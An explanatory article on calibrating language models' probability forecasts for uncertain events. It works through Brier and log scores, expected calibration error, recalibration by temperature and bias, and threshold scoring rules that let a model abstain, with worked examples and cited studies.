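# Calibration of language models on hard-to-predict outcomes, and evaluation that allows abstention

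## What calibration and abstention mean for a language model

People now ask language models for forecasts as well as facts. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance should occur. A model abstains when it declines to answer. Calibration and abstention matter most for questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a negotiation will end in a deal. If the seller of a used bicycle asks for $120, the buyer offers $90, the seller comes down to $110, and the buyer has not yet replied, a model could estimate the probability of a deal or abstain.

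A flat "yes" or "no" would leave out most of what a good forecaster could tell. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a test from unfinished conversations like this one. They point out that "Sounds good!" and "No thanks" may be equally fluent next lines, so fluency does not settle which is more likely. The buyer may not have decided, or may find a cheaper bicycle tonight. Outcome uncertainty here means uncertainty about an event that the available information does not settle, however good the predictor.

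If the same model is asked for the boiling point of ethanol, the answer is in any handbook, so the only doubt is about whether the model's reply is correct. This is answer uncertainty. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) studies both kinds of uncertainty, using exam and logic questions for answer uncertainty and unfinished conversations for the other kind. Statisticians call uncertainty "epistemic" when it comes from missing knowledge and "aleatoric" when it lies in the events themselves. More knowledge can remove answer uncertainty altogether. In the bicycle example it can only reduce the uncertainty, because someone who knew the buyer's budget would forecast better, but part of the doubt concerns things that have not happened yet.

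A probability of 60% alone doesn't show whether the doubt comes from ignorance or is irreducible. The textbook way to separate the two is to take many plausible models, measure how much they disagree, and count the disagreement as ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method fails for a deployed language model because there are no other models to compare it with. The calculation therefore classifies all of the model's doubt as irreducible, including doubt that looking up a fact would remove. The model may still contain the information needed to tell the two apart. The paper cites a 2024 result by Ahdritz and colleagues in which small classifiers, reading a model's internal activations, could separate inherently unanswerable questions from those that a larger model can answer.

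### Getting a probability out of a model

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score $Z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. So one can ask "Will they make a deal?" and read off the probability of "yes" as the next token:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{Z_{\text{yes}}}}{\sum_t e^{Z_t}}$$

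This token probability takes a single run of the model to obtain, but it requires access to numbers that a company may not release. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed commercial services typically expose only the text. OpenAI and DeepSeek did offer token probabilities in 2025, but only for the 20 most likely tokens (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025, *Certain but not Probable?*).

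In their experiment, they told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, five times each, and then five more times with the word "fair" added. Every reply was "heads", with an average token probability of at least 0.998. That figure measures how likely the model is to write "heads" next, which has little to do with how a coin lands. For a yes-or-no question about an event, the probability of the token "yes" may match the probability of the event, but nothing guarantees it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a further problem with longer answers. Many wordings can express the same meaning, so the model's probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when all its likely answers name the same city.

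The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a stated probability, such as "65%", which a small program extracts from the text. This method requires only the text and, again, one run. But models generate the number as they do any other text, and they tend to produce high, round numbers. Xu and colleagues report that stated confidence tracks accuracy only weakly.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives its most common answer. If that answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, the confidence is 0.6. Like a stated probability, this measure needs only the model's text output, but taking ten samples requires running the model ten times. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work that found agreement among samples often better calibrated than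 stated confidence. That finding applies to questions with a right answer, and it's much less clear that it holds for predictions of events. In the coin toss example, a model that answered "heads" in all ten samples would have an agreement score of 1.0, even though the true probability is 50%.

### Calibration, discrimination and recalibration

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so no single outcome can show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. Even with perfect calibration, about 30% of the events given that probability do not happen. Calibration is also easy to achieve. If 60 of 100 negotiations end in a deal, a forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in identifying which negotiations are in trouble. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not (or, for questions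 with settled answers, to right answers than to wrong ones).

A forecaster might instead say 90% for 50 of the negotiations, of which 45 succeed, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 succeed. These probabilities match the observed frequencies and also separate the promising cases from the doubtful ones. A colleague who sorts the cases into the same two groups and says 99% and 80% has the same discrimination but very poor calibration, which is easy to correct.

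The repair is recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities with a simple function. Sicilia and colleagues use this one:

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad z' = \frac{z}{\tau} - \beta, \qquad p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z'}}$$

The first step converts the probability $p$ to log-odds, a scale with zero at 50% and no upper or lower limit. The second divides by a temperature $\tau$ and subtracts a bias $\beta$. The third converts the result back to a probability. The formula needs only $p$, so it works equally well for token probabilities and stated ones. However, a stated 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so it has to be moved slightly toward 50% first.

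A temperature above 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. At $\tau = 2$, 90% becomes 75%, 10% becomes 25%, and 50% doesn't change. The bias shifts every forecast in the same direction, which corrects a model that predicts too many deals. Adding a bias of $\beta = 0.5$ at that temperature lowers the 75% to about 65% and the 25% to about 17%. A temperature of about 1.05 and a bias of about 2.2 turn the colleague's 99% and 80% back into 90% and 30%.

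Whether a model's probabilities should be made more or less extreme depends on the model and the task. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater whose underlying models give probabilities too close to 0.5, often 0.6 for an event with a true chance of 0.85. The system's last step therefore recalibrates forecasts by moving them away from 0.5. With no bias term, a temperature of about 0.23 would move 0.6 to 0.85, but it would also move 0.7 to 0.97, so fitting a temperature on a handful of cases would be rash. For flagging harmful content, by contrast, *Safety-Flag* (2026) found every general-purpose model overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0.

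Fitting $\tau$ and $\beta$ takes examples with known outcomes, generally about 250 in the negotiation work, and Lin and colleagues stress that these must resemble the cases the model will meet in use. If the examples mix several domains, a low overall error can hide larger errors within each one. *Chinese Decision* (2026) fitted one temperature across several domains for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The overall expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over bins of similar forecasts) fell to 0.28%, but it was between 1.1% and 4.0% within the separate domains, because overconfidence in one had cancelled underconfidence in another.

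Recalibrating with a temperature and bias does not change discrimination. For any positive temperature, the function is increasing, so it keeps forecasts in the same order. After recalibration, a forecaster who always says 60% will still give the same probability for every event, even if that probability is no longer 60%.

### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model and changes its parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with the output the model should produce. For negotiations, an example is an unfinished conversation labeled "yes" if it ended in a deal and "no" if it did not. The training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. If the model gave "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, the loss is 0.51 when the deal happens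 and 0.92 when it fails. Similar conversations end differently, so the program cannot bring the loss to zero by pushing every forecast to an extreme. If seven in ten conversations of some type end in a deal, the average loss for that type is lowest when the model gives "yes" 70%.

This works for token probabilities because they change smoothly as the parameters change. A stated probability is written text, and there is no smooth path back from the text to the parameters. Reinforcement learning gets around the obstacle by trial and error. The model writes an output, a rule gives that output a number called the reward, and the training program makes high-reward outputs more likely in future and low-reward outputs less likely. Nobody has to supply the ideal output, only a way of scoring whatever comes. For a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $O$ (1 for a deal, 0 for none), Sicilia and colleagues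 use a logarithmic score as the reward:

$$R = O \ln p + (1-O)\ln(1-p)$$

A forecast of 70% earns −0.36 if the deal happens and −1.20 if it collapses. A forecast of 95% earns −0.05 or −3.00, so the more confident forecast is penalized more heavily when it is wrong. A correctness-only reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. Even a well-chosen reward is noisy. Xu and colleagues warn that a single outcome can reward luck, and for real events the reward arrives only after the event has resolved.

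### Abstention and who takes over

A model abstains when it declines to answer or predict, under a scoring rule that scores "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. A forecast of 50% claims that about half of such events happen, which can be checked, so it is not an abstention. Abstaining is a further decision, usually made when confidence falls below some threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

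Abstaining makes most sense when someone or something else, often a person, can step in. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani argue that a system should show its uncertainty so that users can scrutinise an answer and intervene before it does harm. In *Safety-Flag*, a model keeps the half of the items on which it is most confident and passes the rest to a human reviewer. On the items they keep, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate falls from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo-2-7B, the weakest model in the comparison, still gets 24.7% wrong.

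When a system abstains from making its own forecast, it can use a market price instead. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compares ten models with prices on 150 such markets and proposes that a system should choose, for each question, whether to forecast directly, search the web first, or defer to the price. Seven of the ten models, with web search, beat the price when it was between 40% and 60%, but none did when it was below 10% or above 90%.

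Abstention depends on discrimination, since the system has to rank answers that are likely to be wrong below those that are likely to be right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured what share of questions in African languages seven models could answer while keeping their error rate as low as it was in English. The average was 7.6%. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change this share. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 50.8%.

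A good probability estimate is also not enough on its own to make a decision. Lin and colleagues compare an agent (a model that acts through software tools) about to open the wrong file with one about to email the wrong person. The risk of error may be the same in both cases, but only opening the wrong file is easy to undo.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Sicilia and colleagues report that, in their negotiation tests, fine-tuning let small models compete with models ten times their size. No single kind of study can establish whether, and under what conditions, this result holds in other settings.

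Researchers can use theory to prove which behaviour a score or reward favours, but not whether a real model will learn it. Benchmarks measure how finished models behave on a fixed set of questions. If the questions concern past events, the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data, so a good score may reflect memory. Training experiments come closest to showing cause, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. These experiments need test data from situations outside the training set, or any improvement may only reflect familiarity with one dataset.

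A larger model can be better calibrated without being better at expressing doubt. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, but the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task. Calibration improved because the larger models were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to a stated confidence that hardly changed.

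Live tournaments use questions that are still open when models submit their forecasts, so the models cannot have memorised the outcomes. These tournaments are slow, and a question can no longer serve as a test once its event resolves. Questions also differ between tournaments, so it is hard to compare the scores of models that entered different ones.

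## Why accuracy misleads and what proper scoring rules measure

Every study needs a score, a rule that turns forecasts and outcomes into a number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. To compute it from probabilities, researchers count forecasts of 50% or more as "yes" and lower ones as "no". Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that forecasts of 55% and 95% then count as the same prediction. This does little harm on easy questions, where good forecasts are near 0% or 100% anyway, but on hard questions it discards most of the information in a forecast.

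In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, 50 have an 80% chance of ending in a deal and 50 have a 40% chance. To remove the effect of luck, we assume that exactly 40 of the first group and 20 of the second end in a deal. Three forecasters must each give a probability for every negotiation. Forecaster A always says 60%, the overall share of deals. Forecaster B says 80% for the first group and 40% for the second. Forecaster C sorts the cases as B does, but says 100% for the first group and 0% for the second.

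A in effect predicts a deal all 100 times and is right 60 times. B and C both predict a deal in the promising half, where they are right 40 times, and no deal in the doubtful half, where they are right 30 times, so both have an accuracy of 70%. But C was certain of ten deals that fell through and ruled out twenty that went ahead, so a seller who planned around its forecasts would have faced some unexpected costs.

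Accuracy is still the usual headline figure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI had included some in its GPT-4 report.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with 1 for a deal and 0 for none, so lower is better. When B says 80%, a deal gives (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a failure gives 0.8² = 0.64, which averages 0.16 over the promising half. The doubtful half averages 0.24, so B's score is 0.20. A, who never looked at the individual negotiations, gets 0.24. C gets 0 for each of 70 correct forecasts and 1 for each of 30 wrong ones, which averages 0.30, so C now ranks below A.

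According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier proposed the score in 1950 as one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy stated the general idea in 1956. A score is proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report makes their expected score worse.

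The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Let $p$ be the probability of the event and $q$ the forecast. The forecaster receives $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the forecast. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so only an honest forecast gets the lowest expected score. Forecasting 100% for an event with an 80% chance adds 0.04 to C's expected score, and forecasting 0% for an event with a 40% chance adds 0.16.

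The squaring is essential. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. This is a straight line in $q$, so unless $p$ is exactly 50%, it is lowest at one end, and forecasters would do best by always saying 0% or 100%. On the 100 negotiations, C, who exaggerates most, would get the best average score, 0.30, compared with 0.40 for B and 0.48 for A.

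Accuracy has a milder version of this defect. For a negotiation with an 80% chance of a deal, every forecast above 50% has the same expected accuracy, so B neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions, but never as the main measure.

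The other widely used proper score is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. (With the sign reversed, it is the reward that Sicilia and colleagues used to train stated probabilities.) An honest forecast is again the best one, because reporting $q$ raises the expected score by

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when $q = p$ and positive for every other $q$. A's log score is 0.67 and B's is 0.59. C's is infinite, since a single event to which C gave no chance is enough. If C retreated to 99% and 1%, the log score would be 1.39, still more than twice B's, while the Brier score would hardly move, from 0.30 to 0.29. A confident error on one question can cost at most 1 on the Brier score, but there is no limit to what it can cost on the log score.

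*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists the spherical score as strictly proper, along with the log and Brier scores. It is bounded, like the Brier score, and also ranks B first, A second and C last. Proper scores agree only that the true probability is the best forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so evaluators still have to choose one that suits the use.

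### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A Brier score of 0.30 does not show what C did wrong, but we can find out by grouping the events that received the same forecast $f$. If $r_f$ is the share of events in a group that happened, the algebra of the proof applies with $r_f$ in place of $p$, so the group's average score is $(f - r_f)^2 + r_f(1-r_f)$. The second term is the variance of the outcomes within the group.

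Write $\bar r$ for the share of all events that happened. The variance of all the outcomes together, $\bar r(1-\bar r)$, equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' frequencies. This is the law of total variance, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses for the same purpose. Substituting it in, with bars for averages over all forecasts, gives

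$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\overline{(f-r_f)^2}}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\overline{(r_f-\bar r)^2}}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar r(1-\bar r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Weather forecasters have used this split since the 1970s, calling its parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is misleading, because a lower value is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives a simple test from the formula: a forecast is useful if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration.

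| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 60%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

C's miscalibration is the average of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16. B and C discriminate equally well, because both separate a group where 80% of negotiations succeed from one where 40% do. Recalibration would therefore turn C into B, but it cannot help A, so C is the better forecaster to start from even though its current score is worse than A's.

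To measure discrimination alone, many papers use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For event forecasts, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A and about 0.71 for both B and C. For answers to settled questions, researchers compare right answers with wrong ones in the same way.

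The uncertainty term is the variance of the outcomes before anyone looks at the individual cases, so it is the same for every forecaster on the same questions. It is easy to mistake for the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. B has already lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.20, and better information could lower it further, but the table doesn't show how far.

Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193 on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, when given only the wording of each question. Li and colleagues split this score into miscalibration (0.012), discrimination (0.034) and uncertainty (0.215). Perfect recalibration would have improved the score only to about 0.181. Most of the possible improvement lay in better distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, which would have required more information or better use of the information the model had.

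*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the Brier score's decomposition to strictly proper scores in general, for questions with any finite number of possible outcomes.

### What a low calibration error leaves out

Researchers who report calibration usually report the expected calibration error (ECE) on its own. The bins are often ten of equal width, and the gap in each bin counts in proportion to the number of forecasts there:

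$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\bar f_m - r_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ forecasts fall in bin $m$, with average forecast $\bar f_m$ and observed frequency $r_m$. C's gaps are 20 and 40 percentage points, so its ECE is 0.30. A and B both have an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same complaint about answer uncertainty, noting that a model can lower its ECE toward zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

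The less useful forecaster can even have the better ECE. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, so this forecaster has the worse ECE. But the second forecaster's Brier score is about 14% lower, and therefore better, as it should be, because this forecaster narrowed the likely winners to five.

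*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) describes a recalibration method that greatly reduced calibration error but made the predictions much worse. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) had recommended recalibrating image classifiers by replacing each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without the usual step of making the probabilities add up to one. Resin reran this method on seven classifiers. On a dataset with 100 classes, miscalibration fell by more than 90%, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy dropped from 78% to 48%. The method gives every probability in a bin the same new value, so it erases the classifier's distinctions between them. A smoothed, increasing recalibration function lowered miscalibration slightly and kept discrimination intact.

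ECE also depends on the bins. With a single bin, C's average forecast is 50% against an observed 60%, and the ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.10 because forecasts that are too high in one half partly cancel forecasts that are too low in the other. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) shows the same dependence in real answers to exam questions. For the same GPT-5.2 answers and stated probabilities, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, and 0.102 with twenty bins of equal width.

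ECE is especially sensitive to binning for language models because their stated probabilities cluster on a few round numbers, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move a large share of the answers into another bin. Comparisons can still hold, as when Dai and Wang tested three confidence scales and found the same order by ECE with ten, fifteen or twenty bins. But the difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in another may come only from different binning.

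ECE is also statistically biased, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores above zero on a finite test. Chance alone creates gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and the formula takes their absolute values, so they can't cancel out. Among ten events with a 70% chance, the observed frequency misses 70% by about 11 percentage points on average. Narrower bins increase the bias because they hold fewer forecasts.

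### Comparing a score with a reference forecast

Proper scores have a practical drawback that may explain why people reach for ECE. Sicilia and colleagues note that Brier scores have no natural unit and often vary over a small range on any one task. A difference between 0.24 and 0.20 looks trivial, even though it separates a forecaster who knows nothing about individual negotiations from one who knows a good deal. Their remedy is the skill score:

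$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{ref}}}$$

The reference is usually a constant forecast of the average outcome. Its Brier score is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.24 here. Against this reference, A's skill is 0, B's is about 17% and C's is −25%. Sicilia and colleagues interpret skill as the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecaster explains, like the $R^2$ of a regression. Skill depends on the choice of reference, so A's rises to 4% against a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25.

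A raw score can mislead without a reference to compare it with. In the tests by Li and colleagues, always forecasting the average outcome would have given a Brier score of 0.216 on questions that closed from the end of June 2025 onward. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, a skill of about minus 8% relative to that reference, even though it beat the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, a skill of about 15%. The reference has a slight advantage because its average comes from the test questions themselves, and nobody could have known it exactly in advance.

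A skill score is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Their accuracies ranged only from 64% to 69%, but their skill ranged from plus 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 to minus 80% for GPT-5.2. Unlike the difference between B and C, some of this gap may come from how GPT-5.2 reported its probabilities. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once.

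If those numbers had been probabilities of "yes", nearly all of GPT-5.2's answers would have been "yes", and about 40% of them would have been right, since 40% of the events happened. But 65% were right. GPT-5.2 probably often answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that "no", which the scoring treated as confidence in "yes". Nel's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 have a milder version of the same mismatch. Only Claude's result is easy to interpret, and it shows a small positive skill.

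With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so a forecaster can give the right outcome some probability and still have negative skill. The benchmark *FutureSim* (2026) gives the example of a forecast for the 2026 Super Bowl that assigns 15% to the eventual winner, Seattle, and 55% to Kansas City. The squared errors for those two teams alone add up to about 1.02, which is enough to bring the skill below zero, the score the benchmark gives for abstaining.

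A Brier score of zero would require certainty about every event, so no honest forecaster can expect one on questions with uncertain outcomes. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows by simulation that even true probabilities can score close to 0.25 when about half the events happen. The score also varies by chance. If the 100 negotiations played out at random, A would beat B in about one set in a hundred. With 20 negotiations, split in the same way, A would beat B in about one set in ten.

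### Rare events and wrong labels

The most serious objection to the Brier score concerns rare events. Jewson's *The problem with the Brier score* uses a simple example, an event with a 10% chance and two wrong forecasts of 0% and 25%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, although most people would call it the worse mistake because it denies a real danger. Jewson concludes that the Brier score cannot be trusted to choose between two forecasts.

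When an event has a 10% chance of happening, the Brier score favors a forecast of 0% over one of 25% on average, because 0% is 10 percentage points from the true probability and 25% is 15 points away. The honest forecast of 10% still scores better than both. But the Brier score is a poor way to rank imperfect forecasters when overlooking a rare event would be disastrous. The log score suits that purpose better because it gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens.

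Paleka and colleagues show how the same property can distort a benchmark of 100 questions, 50 of them coin tosses with a 50% chance and 50 of them rare events with a 5% chance. Always giving the right base rate scores 0.25 on the coin tosses and 0.0475 on the rare events. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the coin tosses, and averages 0.125. Another gives the base rate for the rare events but improves the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, even though the first could not have done any better on the rare events.

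Separate skill scores for the two kinds of question show the imbalance. The expert on rare events has a skill of 100% on rare events and 0% on coin tosses, while the winner has 0% on rare events and 40% on coin tosses. Whoever runs the benchmark then has to decide openly how much each kind should count, instead of accepting the weights that result from adding up squared errors.

Using the log score everywhere would cause a different problem, because some outcomes in test data are recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues mention disputed rulings on Polymarket and an error rate of 1% to 5% when an automated search settled the outcomes. A forecaster who rightly gives an event a 0.1% chance takes a log penalty of 6.9 if the event is wrongly recorded as having happened. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a fraction $\eta$ of the outcomes have the wrong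 label. A forecaster then gets a better expected log score by keeping every forecast between $2\eta/(1+2\eta)$ and one minus that value. With 5% of labels wrong, the limits are about 9% and 91%.

Wrong labels also shift the best Brier forecast away from the true probability, but an honest forecaster who ignores them loses at most $\eta^2$ per question, which is 0.0025 at the same 5% error rate. The Brier score is therefore safer when labels are doubtful, while the log score is safer when the main worry is missing a rare event. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both, together with calibration.

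## How scores that allow abstention work

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers but not for blanks. The threshold score applies this idea to language models. The tester picks a confidence threshold $t$ of at least 0 and below 1. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

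$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive when the model's chance of being right, $p$, is above the threshold $t$, and negative when $p$ is below it. Abstaining always scores 0, so a model does best on average by answering exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0$, wrong answers carry no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, and any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at $t = 0.5$, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$, because at a threshold of 90% one wrong answer has to cancel nine right ones.

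Chow described the rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), as the rule that rejects the fewest cases for a given error rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors. This matters for language models because they have only their own estimate of $p$ to compare with $t$.

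Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that benchmarks should use such penalties and should state them in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and hold back when errors are expensive. Their prompts use a different scale from the one above, and other papers use further ones:

| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
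|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1−t) |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 |
| Both scaled by t | 1−t | 0 | −t |

Kalai and colleagues' prompts use the second scale. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the third, on which answering has an expected score of $p - t$. A model that averages $U$ on the first scale averages $(1-t)U$ on the third and, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, $t + (1-t)U$ on the second. At any one threshold, all three scales rank models in the same order, because converting between them only multiplies scores by a positive number and adds a constant.

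The size of the differences does depend on the scale. A score of −2.0 on the first scale at $t = 0.9$ is −0.2 on the third, so readers need to know the scale to judge whether a gap is large. Averaging over several thresholds can also produce conflicting results on different scales, because the first gives much more weight to errors at high thresholds.

### The three forecasters at different stakes

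Forecasters A, B and C from the 100 negotiations can take this test too. Each predicts the outcome it considers likelier, and abstains if its confidence in that outcome does not exceed $t$. A is 60% confident in a deal every time. B is 80% confident in a deal for the promising half and 60% confident in "no deal" for the doubtful half. C is always 100% confident. Their average scores per question are:

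| Forecaster | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 60%) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B (80% or 40%) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |

At $t = 0.5$ all three answer everything, and B and C tie because they are right equally often. At $t = 0.75$ A abstains on everything. B answers only the promising half, where 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones earn 40 − 30 = 10 points. C still answers everything, gaining 70 points but losing 90 on its 30 errors. At $t = 0.9$ B abstains on everything too, while C loses 270 points for the same 30 errors.

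The ranking therefore depends on how large the penalty for a wrong answer is relative to the reward for a correct one. C scores the same as B when the two are equal, but far worse than a forecaster who always abstains when the penalty is nine times the reward.

On yes-or-no questions, a model's confidence in the more likely answer is always at least 50%, so a threshold below 50% never makes it abstain. Lower thresholds matter only when there are more than two possible answers. For example, a model may be only 30% sure of its best guess at someone's birthday.

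### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

A tester who does not know what mistakes will cost can average over all thresholds. On the scale of $1-t$, 0 and $-t$, let $q$ be the model's confidence in its answer and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model scores $c - t$ at every threshold below $q$, where it answers, and 0 at every threshold above $q$, where it abstains. With all thresholds from 0 to 1 counting equally, the average is

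$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = cq - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,c - (q-c)^2\right]$$

The last step holds because $c^2 = c$ when $c$ is 0 or 1. The squared term is the Brier score of the model's confidence in its own answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression and uses it as a training reward, but without the factor of one half because its scale is twice as wide.

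B scores 0.25 on this average, C 0.20 and A 0.18. C beats A despite having a worse Brier score, because the term $c$ adds credit for correct answers and C is right more often. That credit comes from the thresholds below 0.5, where nobody can gain by abstaining from a yes-or-no question. Averaging only over thresholds from 0.5 to 1 removes the credit and leaves exactly $0.25 - (q-c)^2$, the improvement in Brier score over always saying 50%. B then scores 0.05, A 0.01 and C −0.05, the same order as their Brier scores.

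This connection holds much more widely. Schervish proved in 1989 that, under some technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of threshold scores. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues. In Schervish's version, someone bets on the event whenever the forecast exceeds their threshold $t$, gaining $1-t$ if the event happens and losing $t$ if it does not. The forecaster does not choose a side, but the formula above still applies, with the forecast in place of $q$ and the outcome in place of $c$. Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, weighting all thresholds equally gives the same ranking as the Brier score over the full range.

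Other weights give other proper scores. Putting all the weight on $t = 0.5$ gives accuracy, which is why accuracy is the same whether a forecast is 55% or 95%. Weights proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$ give the log score. The weight at 0.99 is about 25 times the weight at 0.5, and the weights grow without limit towards 0 and 1, so the log score severely penalizes forecasts that are nearly certain and wrong. Wu and colleagues exclude both ends of the range to keep the penalty finite.

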